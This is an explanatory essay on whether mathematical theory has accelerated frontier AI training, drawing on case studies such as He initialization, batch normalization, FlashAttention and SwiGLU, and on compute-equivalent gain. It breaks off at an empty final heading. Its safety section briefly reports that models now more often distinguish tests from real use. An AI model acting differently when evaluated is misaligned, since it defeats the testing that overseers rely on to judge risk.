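# Has Deep Learning Theory Accelerated Frontier AI?

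## How frontier models are trained and what theorists study

Researchers disagree about how much mathematical theory has contributed to progress in AI. Many practitioners think developers improve models by running experiments, and that theorists explain the gains afterwards, if at all. Others point to a few cases where a calculation or fitted formula appears to have changed how companies train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date.

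In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) concede that practitioners found their training methods "largely through trial and error" and that theory plays little part in their daily work. But they argue that theory already helps developers divide their computing budgets and carry settings over from small models to large ones.

### A small network

Today's general-purpose AI systems are built with deep learning. Developers give a program called a neural network many examples instead of writing rules by hand. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the network, called weights or parameters, until its outputs fit the examples.

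Suppose a network predicts the monthly rent of a flat, in hundreds of euros, from its number of rooms. The smallest version has one weight, w, and multiplies the number of rooms by it. If w starts at 1, the network predicts a rent of 2 for a two-room flat whose actual rent is 6. The loss is a number that measures this error, often the squared difference, which here is (2 − 6)² = 16.

Training lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient is the slope of the loss, that is, how fast the loss changes as w increases. In this case it equals −16, so a larger w would reduce the error. A gradient step moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate, η, sets how far:

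new w = old w − η × gradient

With η = 0.1, the weight moves from 1 to 2.6, the prediction rises to 5.2 and the loss drops to 0.64. With η = 0.001, the loss drops only from 16 to about 15.7. With η = 0.3, the weight overshoots to 5.8, the loss climbs to about 31, and every further step increases it. *Predictable Scale* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same two failures in language models, where training diverges when the learning rate is too high and is very slow when it is too low.

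In practice, the algorithm averages the gradients of several examples before it takes a step, and the batch size is the number of examples in that average. If we add a one-room flat with a rent of 2 to the batch, its gradient is −2, the average becomes −9, and the same learning rate of 0.1 now moves w only to 1.9. Larger batches give a steadier average, but each step requires more computation.

Useful networks contain many units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative sum with zero. Neurons form layers, and each layer feeds the next. Width is the number of neurons in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. A network that predicts rent from two inputs (rooms and distance from the city centre), with two layers of three neurons and one output, has 6 + 9 + 3 = 18 weights. Doubling its width to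 six gives 12 + 36 + 6 = 54, because the number of weights between two layers of equal width grows with the square of the width. Width, depth, learning rate and batch size are hyperparameters, which are settings that developers choose before training starts.

A language model follows the same principle. It takes in text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The loss is low when the model assigned a high probability to the token that actually came next. Settings vary widely between models. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from Hugging Face, a company that publishes open models, describes a small model for trial runs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a very large one, V4-Pro.

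| Setting | Trial model, Hugging Face | V4-Pro, *DeepSeek-V4* |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | about 1 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Width | 2,048 | 7,168 |
| Depth (layers) | 16 | 61 |
| Batch size (tokens) | 1.5 million | up to 94.4 million |
| Highest learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |
| Training text (tokens) | 45 billion | 33 trillion |

### Pretraining, post-training and trial runs

Pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, trains a network to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. It produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. It usually includes fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the algorithm makes the rewarded ones more likely. For V4, DeepSeek applied both methods to separate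 specialist models and finished with distillation, which trains one model to match the outputs of others.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by over 100 experts, earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data, but recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and extra computation at the time of use. This matters to the dispute about theory because Simon and colleagues still list as an open question whether researchers can learn anything useful about reinforcement learning from their simplified, solvable models.

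Developers perform the largest training run only once because it is so expensive. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) describes a model with 155 billion weights whose pretraining took about 98 times as much compute (the number of arithmetic operations) as all the small runs used to choose its learning rate. Trying two learning rates at full size would have doubled the pretraining compute. Small runs take little enough compute to repeat many times. Li and colleagues trained 3,700 language models from scratch, using nearly one million hours of chip time, to learn how the best learning rate and batch size vary with the size of the model and its data.

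The learning rate is only one of dozens of choices that developers test. Hugging Face ran more than 100 trials for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights. Trials and debugging used 161,280 chip hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run. At larger companies, the final run appears to account for an even smaller share of computing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that final runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly later periods. The rest of the spending covers experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. The estimates have wide margins of error.

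In each trial, a team starts from a design that works, changes one thing, and keeps the change if it improves the results. Hugging Face recommends this routine partly because plausible reasoning often fails. Adding scientific papers to the training text, for instance, can make a small model worse, even though they look like ideal material. A team can also keep a change without knowing why it works. When sudden jumps in the loss disrupted the training of V4, DeepSeek's engineers found two remedies. One limited certain values inside the network to a fixed range. The other used a slightly older copy of the weights to compute the network's routing, which sends each token through only some of the weights. *DeepSeek-V4* calls the theoretical explanation of both an "open question".

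Small trials can mislead, though. The Russian company Yandex chose settings for an 80-billion-weight model by extrapolating from smaller runs. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that values inside the network grew unstably at the predicted learning rate, and the team had to add a separate correction to the loss. Data-enrichment methods that had worked in short runs also needed substantial revision before they helped in the full one. Hugging Face concludes from its own trials that a change that hurts a small model can be ruled out for a large one, but a change that helps needs a longer test. A dependable rule for moving from small models to large ones would therefore be very valuable to a developer.

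### The questions of deep learning theory

Deep learning theory uses mathematics to derive, from stated assumptions, how neural networks train and how well they work on new data. The one-weight rent network shows how this differs from experiment. An experimenter would try learning rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and keep the best. A theorist would start from the loss, (2w − 6)², which is a parabola with a curvature (second derivative) of 8. Gradient descent on a parabola converges only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the curvature, here 0.25. This result covers every learning rate, but it depends on the loss being a parabola, which is not true of any deep network.

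Whether training converges is a much harder question for real models. The loss of a deep network depends on billions of weights and has no simple bowl shape, so the classical guarantees do not apply. Simon and colleagues review a regularity found in experiments that compute each step from the whole dataset. The steepest curvature of the loss rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, and then hovers there. This is the threshold above which the parabola calculation predicts divergence, yet training does not diverge. Theorists later traced this to the parts of the loss that a parabola leaves out. Because of these parts, when the weights begin to oscillate, the oscillation pushes them towards flatter regions.

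A second puzzle is generalization, the ability of a trained network to handle data it has never seen. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, sets out the classical expectation. The extra error on new data should grow with the number of weights and shrink with the number of examples, so a network with a billion weights ought to memorize its examples and fail on others. In practice large networks generalize well. Singular learning theory, the approach that Hoogland presents, replaces the count of weights with a measure of complexity, λ. Roughly, λ is low when many neighbouring settings of the weights work almost equally well. For n examples and an average loss L, the theory favours the solution with the smallest value of

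n × L + λ × log n

With few examples, the formula can favor a simple solution despite its higher loss. As n grows, the first term dominates and the formula favors the more accurate solution. But the formula describes an idealized statistical learner, not the gradient steps that developers use. Hoogland acknowledges this gap and relies on experiments to check whether the predictions hold for gradient-based training.

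Theorists also study what happens as the number of neurons in each layer grows without limit. A neuron with n inputs adds up n terms, so if its random starting weights have a fixed size, the sum grows like √n. Shrinking the starting weights like 1/√n keeps the sum stable. If researchers then train the network without further adjustment, each weight hardly moves, though the many tiny movements together still change the output. The mathematics becomes exactly solvable, but the neurons inside the network keep responding to their inputs as they did at the start, so the network develops no new features, such as detectors for edges in an image. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that theories with fixed features cannot by themselves explain how networks form internal representations.

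Features do develop under a different scaling, in which the weights of the last layer shrink like 1/n and the other weights have to move further to compensate. The same contrast appears in networks of ordinary size. Simon and colleagues repeat an experiment in which a network 200 neurons wide imitates a network of three neurons. When the wide network's output is multiplied by 0.1, its neurons gradually line up with the three, but when the multiplier is 30, they barely move, even though the loss still falls. Work on the limit in which features develop led to maximal update parametrization, a rule for adjusting learning rates and starting weights as width increases. This rule is one of the main cases in the dispute over whether theory speeds up progress.

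### Safety as a motive, and dual use

Some researchers pursue this work to predict what training will produce before anyone deploys the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, that pre-release tests do not reliably indicate risk in use, and that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. The underlying difficulty, according to Hoogland, is that two models can behave identically on all the training data and still diverge once people use them. He compares the present with the early 1800s, when engineers improved steam engines by tinkering and boilers exploded, decades before thermodynamics explained how the engines worked.

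On this view, the most useful theory would connect training data to behaviour. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that most methods of alignment (making models act as their developers intend) work by shaping the training data. The data then shape structures inside the network that determine how it behaves in new situations. The paper concludes that alignment requires a deep understanding of each link, though it also considers the objections that such understanding may be unnecessary or out of reach. The safety benefit is still largely a hope, and Simon and colleagues likewise list rigorous foundations for AI safety among the goals of a mature theory.

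The same knowledge could make models more capable. Research that serves safety and also increases what AI can do is called dual-use. Hoogland writes that "alignment techniques are capability techniques". Reinforcement learning improves reasoning when the reward is an automatic check of mathematical answers, and makes an assistant more agreeable when the reward is based on human preferences. A theory of which data lead to which behaviour would help with both. Researchers call it a capabilities externality when safety research raises general capabilities as a side effect. Its size depends partly on whether developers can use the theory to train models differently, or only to understand methods they already have.

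## What counts as theory, and what counts as accelerating progress

People who disagree about how much theory has contributed often mean different things by "theory". Someone who believes that it already guides the training of large models may be counting scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to measurements, while someone who disagrees may count only results that follow from a derivation. "Accelerating progress" is also ambiguous. A method that cuts the cost of training by a third could bring better models forward by weeks or months, or not at all if another team was about to publish the same method.

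### Derived theory and other mathematics

In the strict sense, theory means results derived from stated assumptions, like the learning-rate limit for the rent network. An empirical law starts from measurements instead. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models of several sizes and found that the loss fell with training compute, C, roughly as

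loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 19% of the loss above that. The exponent of 0.093 is the value that best fits the experiments. Nobody derived it from how the network works, and it may stop fitting at scales far beyond those tested.

Developers also rely on back-of-the-envelope calculations. A common one estimates training compute as 6 × weights × tokens, because each weight is used in about six arithmetic operations per token. For Hugging Face's trial model, with 1 billion weights and 45 billion tokens, this gives 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations. The estimate helps a team plan its budget, but it doesn't describe how well the model learns, since it is the same for a good learning rate as for a bad one.

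Finally, deep learning borrows mathematics from other fields. Every gradient step uses calculus, and nobody in the dispute doubts that calculus is useful.

Simon and colleagues take a broad view of theory. They cite simple empirical laws as evidence that a theory is emerging, and compare them with the laws of Kepler, Hooke and Ohm in physics. But they also want a mature theory to proceed from first principles, and by that stricter standard a fitted curve is something for theory to explain. Kepler's laws, for example, began as fits to astronomical observations, and Newton derived them decades later. So if a scaling law improves a frontier model, the credit belongs to careful measurement, and other examples are needed to show that derivation has helped.

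### Originating, guiding and explaining

Theory originates a method when someone uses it to derive a technique nobody was using. It guides the search when it narrows the options experimenters try. It explains when it accounts for something that already works.

A theory that only explains today's methods may still guide later ones. Simon and colleagues give the example of flight. Inventors developed aeroplanes through trial and error and by observing nature. Their work helped motivate aerodynamic theory, which engineers then used to design better aircraft. However, supporters of a theory cannot claim this kind of benefit before it occurs.

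Many methods do not fit neatly into one role. Three of the best-known techniques in deep learning show why.

### He initialization

Before training starts, developers fill a network with random weights. The signal fades as it passes through the layers if these weights are too small, and explodes if they are too large. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) derived the right size for networks that use ReLU, a rule by which neurons replace negative sums with zero.

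Take a neuron with n inputs. If its weights are independent and average zero, the variances of the weighted inputs add up:

variance of the sum = n × variance of a weight × average squared input

The inputs come from the previous layer, where ReLU has already replaced the negative sums with zero. Positive and negative sums are equally likely at the start, so ReLU removes half of the average square. This gives

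variance in this layer = ½ × n × variance of a weight × variance in the previous layer

The signal keeps its size if ½ × n × the variance of a weight equals 1, so the variance should be 2/n. For a neuron with n = 4,608 inputs, typical of image networks at the time, the standard deviation of the weights is about 0.021.

Glorot and Bengio (2010) had earlier assumed that neurons pass on negative sums unchanged, and derived a variance of 1/n for the initial weights. In a ReLU network, that choice halves the variance of the signal at every layer. Over 30 layers the variance shrinks by a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion. The typical size of the signal is the square root of the variance, so it shrinks about 33,000-fold. The gradients shrink too as they travel back through the network, so the early layers barely learn.

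Kaiming He and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A 30-layer network learned with a variance of 2/n and stalled completely with 1/n. At 22 layers, both rules worked, although the error began to fall earlier with 2/n. At 14 layers, the error rates were almost the same, at 33.8% and 33.9%.

The formula also explained why the developers of VGG, a well-known image network, had struggled to train their deepest versions. They had used a fixed standard deviation of 0.01, and worked around the problem by training a shallower network first and copying its weights. He and colleagues calculated that, in one of these networks, the fixed setting made the gradient about 17,000 times too small by the time it had travelled from the tenth layer back to the second. The new formula let them skip the workaround, and they credit this for most of their improvement over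 VGG, from 7.1% to 6.5% on a more lenient measure of error.

This is one of the clearest cases of originating in deep learning, because the derivation produced a formula that made it possible to train a network that had previously failed to train. But the benefit was narrower than one would expect from the billionfold figure. The 30-layer network had an error rate of 38.6%, clearly worse than the 14-layer one, and He and colleagues chose to make their best networks wider instead of deeper. The derivation also applies only before training, since the weights depend on the data after the first step.

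### Batch normalization

*Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced a method that rescales the values inside a network during training. Suppose a batch of four examples gives one neuron the sums 2, 4, 6 and 8. Batch normalization subtracts their mean, 5, and divides by their standard deviation, about 2.24, which gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network then multiplies these results by one learned number and adds another, so it can undo the normalization where that lowers the loss. With this method, a leading image classifier matched its original accuracy in one-fourteenth of the training steps.

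Ioffe and Szegedy had a reason to expect this. As the early layers learn, the inputs to later layers keep changing, so the later layers have to readjust. They called this change "internal covariate shift" and argued that fixing the mean and variance of the inputs would reduce it. The argument was plausible, but they did not derive the speed-up from a model of training.

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested the explanation that batch normalization speeds up training by keeping each layer's inputs stable. They trained image networks with batch normalization and added random noise after it, with a mean and variance that changed at every step. This made each layer's inputs less stable than in an ordinary network without normalization. If stability caused the speed-up, the noise should have removed it. But the noisy network trained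 almost as well as the normalized one, and both did much better than the ordinary network. The ordinary network could not train at all with the same noise.

In a second test, Santurkar and colleagues measured how much each layer's gradient changed when the layers before it were updated. Batch normalization often made this change larger. They proposed instead that normalization makes the loss smoother, so the gradient stays accurate over a longer distance and developers can take larger steps. They proved a version of this under simplifying conditions and measured the effect in real networks. Other forms of normalization, which do not stabilize the inputs, worked about as well.

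It is hard to say what role theory played in batch normalization. The covariate-shift idea led Ioffe and Szegedy to the method, but the idea is probably wrong, so this isn't evidence that understanding how networks learn speeds up progress. A hunch or a lucky experiment would have been just as useful. The smoothness explanation came three years later, when the method was already standard.

A smaller piece of reasoning in the original paper has held up better. Suppose a layer adds a learned number, b, to its inputs, and normalization then subtracts the mean. The mean contains b, so b cancels out. If the gradient step ignores the mean's dependence on b, training can increase b forever without changing the loss. Ioffe and Szegedy saw models blow up this way in early experiments, so they made normalization part of the network, where the gradient takes it into account. This calculation guided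 the design even though the paper's broader explanation was doubtful.

### FlashAttention

Language models use an operation called attention, in which each token gathers information from other tokens. For N tokens, the standard program computes an N × N table of scores, writes it to the chip's main memory and reads it back. Chips also have a much faster memory, but it is far too small for the whole table.

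*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) argued that earlier attempts to speed up attention had concentrated on reducing arithmetic, although most of the time goes into moving numbers between slow and fast memory. Its program loads the inputs in small blocks and works on each block in fast memory. It keeps running totals to correct earlier results as new blocks arrive, so it never stores the full table of attention scores. It recalculates parts of the table when it needs them again to compute gradients.

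They proved that the standard method needs on the order of N² memory accesses for long texts, while theirs needs about N² × d²/M. Here d is the number of values that represent each token, typically 64 to 128, and M is the size of the fast memory. Since d² is much smaller than M, there is far less traffic. They also proved that no method giving exactly the same output can do fundamentally better for every size of fast memory. In a test with GPT-2, an early language model, their measurements matched the analysis:

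| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operations (billions) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Memory traffic (gigabytes) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

Theory clearly helped produce FlashAttention. Both main techniques already existed, and the analysis of memory traffic guided Dao and colleagues in combining them. But their theorems would hold even for a network that learned nothing, so FlashAttention is a success for computer science rather than for deep learning theory. A definition of deep learning theory wide enough to include it would also include most of the work behind chips and compilers. Theory would then obviously have accelerated AI, but this would not show how valuable it is to understand how networks learn.

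### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers compare such different kinds of improvement by converting them into compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard measure for techniques that developers apply after training, called the compute-equivalent gain. It is the ratio C′/C, where C is the training compute of a model with the improvement and C′ is the estimated training compute that a model without it would need to perform equally well. If the improved model used 10²⁴ operations and an ordinary one would need 1.4 × 10²⁴, the gain is 1.4.

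Published results often give only a lower bound on the gain. If an improved model outperforms an ordinary model that used five times as much compute, the gain is at least 5.

Gundlach and colleagues apply the measure to training methods and let it vary with scale. In their definition, an old method and a new one are related by a function f, such that

performance of the old method with compute C = performance of the new method with compute C / f(C)

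The value of f at a particular C is the gain at that scale, and it can vary a great deal with scale. One comparison measured the gain from replacing the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, with the Transformer, the attention-based design behind most current language models. The gain was 7.9 at a fairly high loss and 29 at a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach. A gain measured on small models can therefore be badly wrong for a frontier model.

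Measured progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate efficiency gains for a series of ever-larger models that send each token through only some of their weights. The gain grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at about twofold relative to ordinary Transformers.

We also can't simply multiply the gains from separate improvements. Gundlach and colleagues removed four modern components from a small Transformer one at a time, and the gains attributed to each multiplied to a factor of 3.55. When they removed all four together, the the combined gain was only a factor of 1.33. Supporters of theory could easily overstate its total contribution by adding up its successes one by one.

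The three techniques above are also hard to score with this measure. At 14 layers, He initialization has a gain close to 1. At 30 layers, the gain is undefined, because no amount of compute seemed enough to train the network that used the older rule. FlashAttention slightly increases the number of operations, so its gain in compute is a little below 1 even though it saves a lot of time. Gundlach and colleagues exclude it for this reason. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) instead counts it among the advances that improve efficiency at every scale. Both choices are reasonable, depending on the question. Developers pay for chip time, so for them FlashAttention was a large improvement.

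### From gains to months

A gain of 1.4 sounds substantial, but its value in time depends on how quickly everything else is improving. If efficiency grows by a constant factor each year,

months = 12 × log(gain) / log(yearly growth factor)

At a growth factor of 3 per year, a 1.4-fold gain equals 3.7 months of progress. If training compute also grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models, the combined factor is 12.3 and the same gain equals only 1.6 months.

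More recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5-fold a year since 2020. For software, meaning better algorithms and data, the author of an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter offers a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2-fold and 50-fold. With these numbers, a gain of 1.4 is worth the following:

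| Yearly software progress | Months, software progress alone | Months, with 5-fold compute growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| 3-fold | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 50-fold | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The middle column compares the gain with other software improvements. The last column adds compute growth, and it is the better guide to acceleration because developers would have kept buying chips without the new method. It is also less sensitive to the uncertain estimate of software progress. Even if software did not improve, 5-fold annual compute growth would make up for the missing method in 2.5 months. To bring the frontier forward by a year, a method would need about a 15-fold gain if software improves 3-fold a year, and about a 50-fold gain if it improves 10-fold.

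The software figures deserve little trust. The estimates collected in the newsletter essay range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year once their margins of error are included. Even estimates that seem to agree can measure different things. Three well-known ones all imply that costs halve every six to eight months, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay, argues that two concern the cost of training a model and the third the cost of using one. Much of the measured progress also may not come from algorithms. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) attributes most of it to better training text.

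Gundlach and colleagues suspect that measured progress came mainly from developers running a few good methods at ever larger scale. If so, today's methods are improving more slowly than the headline rate implies, and each new gain would be worth more time, up to 2.5 months for a gain of 1.4.

### One-off gains, faster research and larger budgets

The conversion above assumes that a method improves efficiency once. Afterwards the field advances at its old speed, a constant number of months ahead.

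Theory could also make research itself faster, for example by showing which experiments are unnecessary. This benefit would accumulate over time. If software improved 3.3-fold a year instead of 3-fold, the gain would be only 1.1-fold after one year, but it would overtake a one-off gain of 1.4-fold after about three and a half years and keep growing. There is room to cut experiments, since most of the R&D compute in Denain and Wu's estimates went to work other than final training runs. Compute-equivalent gain does not capture this benefit, because it compares finished methods and doesn't count the resources used to find them.

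A third way theory could accelerate progress is by increasing spending. If a company concludes from a formula that a larger model will be better, it may spend more on training. The training method stays the same, so the compute-equivalent gain is exactly 1, but the effect could be large. If training compute grows 5-fold a year, a run ten times larger than planned arrives about 17 months ahead of the trend. Most of the growth in compute comes from spending, since Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. It is harder to tell how much of that spending depends on any formula, because companies also spend more when their products sell and their competitors expand.

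### Lead time

We also need to know the lead time, which is how much earlier a result arrived than it would have without the theory, because none of these figures measures it.

He initialization is a good test case because two teams reached almost the same formula. Sussillo and Abbott (2014), in *Random Walk Initialization for Training Very Deep Feedforward Networks*, followed the gradient backward through the layers. At each layer, random weights make it a little larger or smaller, so the logarithm of its size takes a random walk. They calculated the weight scale at which this walk has no drift. For ReLU networks with N neurons per layer, this gives a weight variance slightly above 2/N, for example 2.05/N when N is 100. For wide layers, this is nearly the same rule that He and colleagues derived from variances.

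Sussillo and Abbott first posted their paper in December 2014, and He and colleagues posted theirs in February 2015 without citing it. Authors can revise a paper after posting it, so these dates don't settle who had the ReLU formula first. Either way, the paper by He and colleagues probably had a very short lead time, because without it other researchers could have found the formula in Sussillo and Abbott's paper at about the same time.

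The lead time of the theory as a whole is a separate question. Both teams knew Glorot and Bengio's 2010 derivation, which may explain why they arrived so close together. Without any theory, engineers would quite possibly still have found the factor of 2, since testing several multiples of 1/n takes only a few trial runs. They might also have needed it less. Batch normalization appeared in the same month as the paper by He and colleagues, and Ioffe and Szegedy presented it partly as a way to be less careful about starting weights.

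Compute-equivalent gain measures how much a method improves models, while lead time measures how much sooner the method appeared than it otherwise would have. Suppose a method lets developers reach a given capability 1.5 months sooner, and would otherwise have appeared two years later. Models then arrive 1.5 months early for two years, after which the advantage disappears unless the earlier models sped up later work. If the lead time were only two months, having the method early would make almost no difference.

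### Project Hindsight and TRACES

People disputed the practical value of research long before deep learning. In the 1960s, two American studies traced successful technologies back to the research behind them and came to opposite conclusions.

Project Hindsight was a US Department of Defense study of whether its spending on research had paid off. It examined 20 weapons systems and identified about 700 research and engineering advances that had made them possible. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who reported the results in *Science* in 1967, classified 91% of the advances as technology and 9% as science. Basic research with no practical goal accounted for 0.3%.

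The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, commissioned a study of its own. The Illinois Institute of Technology Research Institute published it in 1968 as *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science*, or TRACES. It covered five innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and the video tape recorder. The researchers classified about 70% of 341 key events as research done without a particular application in mind.

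Part of the disagreement comes from how far back each team looked. Project Hindsight mostly considered work done since 1945, a span of about 20 years. TRACES went back around 50 years and found that this kind of basic research was most common 20 to 30 years before an innovation, so Project Hindsight would have missed most of it.

The choice of starting date affects any verdict on deep learning too. A history of language models that begins with the Transformer in 2017 will consist largely of engineering, while one that begins in the 1950s will include a lot of mathematics. But the two studies also chose different technologies, and each reached a conclusion that suited its sponsor. Both counted events, and a count cannot show how much later an innovation would have arrived without a particular event.

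## The case that progress comes from trial and error

People who doubt that theory has sped up AI usually make four points. Leading researchers say that practice is ahead of theory. Theorists failed to answer the question they cared about most, which was why large networks generalize. The methods used in today's models came mainly from engineering and experiments. And the largest measured gains came from a new architecture, more compute and better data, which nobody derived from a theory of learning. These points are mostly right, but they are compatible with a larger role for theory than some sceptics accept.

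### The alchemy debate

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received the Test of Time award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy. He argued that researchers had methods that worked but often could not explain them, and gave batch normalization as one example.

In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun called Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong. He replied that engineers almost always build things before theorists understand them, as with the telescope and the steam engine. In his view, theorists prefer simple phenomena and take on a complex one only once it matters in practice. He also thought that demanding theory could do harm. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite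 good results, because nobody could guarantee that training would converge.

If LeCun is right about those years, a preference for provable methods delayed progress. But computers were also slower then and datasets smaller, and he doesn't try to separate these causes. His historical examples show that the inventions came before the theory, but not how much the theory later improved them.

In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht explain that by rigor they mainly meant "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". They wanted researchers to run controlled experiments that isolate a cause, instead of trying things until a benchmark score improves. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods "speed us up", but complained that newcomers couldn't learn from experts whose intuition came from years of private experiments. So both sides of the quarrel accepted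 that trial and error was driving progress.

One example from the speech turned out to need no theory to explain it. Rahimi had cited a change in rounding that disrupted training as a sign of how fragile the standard methods were. A colleague then traced the problem to an ordinary software bug, in which the new rounding turned one setting from 0.999 into 1 and made the program divide by zero.

More recently, Simon and colleagues conceded that theory plays little part in the daily practice of deep learning. Their concession carries more weight than a sceptic's would because they believe a theory of deep learning is coming. *Quick Paper Review*, an online review of their paper from 2026, goes further. After talking to deep learning engineers, the reviewer concluded that these theories have not been useful for language models. The reviewer made an exception for rules that carry settings from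 small models to large ones, such as maximal update parametrization, but added that developers could also have found these by experiment or with a toy model.

This kind of testimony can leave out theory that engineers use without noticing. For example, a software library can set a network's starting weights with the formula that He and colleagues derived, even if the engineer has never read the derivation.

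### SwiGLU

Sceptics often cite a component called SwiGLU. A Transformer alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The standard feed-forward layer multiplies a token's values, x, by a matrix of weights, applies a simple rule such as ReLU, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), the Google engineer Noam Shazeer tried several replacements. The most successful became known as SwiGLU:

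output = (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV) × W₂

W, V and W₂ are matrices of weights, and ⊗ multiplies matching entries. Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Suppose an entry of xV is 3. If the matching entry of xW is 2, Swish gives about 1.76 and the product is about 5.3. If the matching entry is −2, Swish gives about −0.24 and the product is about −0.7. W thus acts as a gate that controls how much of xV gets through.

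The gated layer has three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut its hidden neurons by a third to keep the comparison fair. With 768 values per token, a standard layer with 3,072 hidden neurons has 2 × 768 × 3,072 weights, or about 4.7 million. A gated layer with 2,048 hidden neurons has the same number, 3 × 768 × 2,048.

Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement and credited it to "divine benevolence", but it was easy to measure. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) compared many proposed changes in a single codebase. Early in training, SwiGLU lowered the loss from 2.245 to 2.168, while repeated runs of the same model differed by only about 0.005. At the end of training, the loss was 1.865 without SwiGLU and 1.806 with it. Gundlach and colleagues later estimated the compute-equivalent gain at 1.17.

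Theorists are still working on the reason. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), published six years after the method became available to developers, calls the reason poorly understood and proposes an explanation based on how gates affect the course of training.

However, Shazeer built on gated linear units, which earlier researchers had introduced to help gradients pass through a network. The LSTM had used gates since 1997. Reasoning about gradients therefore contributed to the design, though only experiments showed which gate worked best.

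### The random-label experiment

Before deep learning took off, theorists explained generalization with bounds, which are guarantees on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. A simple one holds with probability 1 − δ:

test error ≤ training error + √((ln K + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here n is the number of training examples and K is the number of functions the model can represent. A model that can represent few functions has little freedom to memorize, so a good training result probably reflects a real pattern.

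A neural network with one million 32-bit weights has up to 2^(32,000,000) possible settings, so ln K is about 22 million. With 50,000 training images, the square root in the bound is about 15. The bound then guarantees only that the test error exceeds the training error by at most 1,500 percentage points, which is true of any model because error rates can't exceed 100 percent.

Many theorists hoped to rescue the approach by showing that training reaches only a small, simple subset of these functions. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, tested this idea. They replaced the correct labels in standard image collections with random ones, so that a photograph of a cat might be labeled "truck", and trained ordinary networks on the result. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and one reached 95.2% accuracy on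 its ImageNet training images. They did no better than chance on new images.

Suppose there are ten labels, so guessing is wrong 90% of the time. If training could reach only simple functions, the gap between training and test error would be small, say 10 points, and a network trained on random labels would get 80% of its training images wrong. In the experiment, the network got almost none wrong, and the gap was about 90 points. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a philosophical analysis of the experiment, gives the same explanation of why the result is a problem for the classical account.

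The same network and training procedure generalize well when the labels are correct. So a bound that depends only on the network and the procedure must allow for a gap of 90 points whether or not the labels are correct, and it can't explain why the network generalizes when they are. Zhang and colleagues also tested regularization techniques, which discourage complex solutions. They found that networks could generalize without these techniques and that adding them did not guarantee generalization.

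This was a serious failure for the main approach at the time, but the experiment does not rule out theories that take the data into account. In singular learning theory, for instance, the complexity measure λ depends on both the data and the network.

The failure to explain why networks generalize also matters less for today's language models than one might expect. A developer can choose a learning rate without that explanation. Memorization is also less of a worry because language models are usually trained on most of their text only once or a few times, whereas image networks were trained on the same photographs many times.

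In 2026, a critic wrote on an online forum that the random-label paper had arguably killed classical deep learning theory. A few days later, after reading more of the research on very wide networks, the critic admitted judging the field too harshly. That research had built up over several years and produced predictions that experiments confirmed. The critic still held that nobody had explained why networks generalize.

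### The methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

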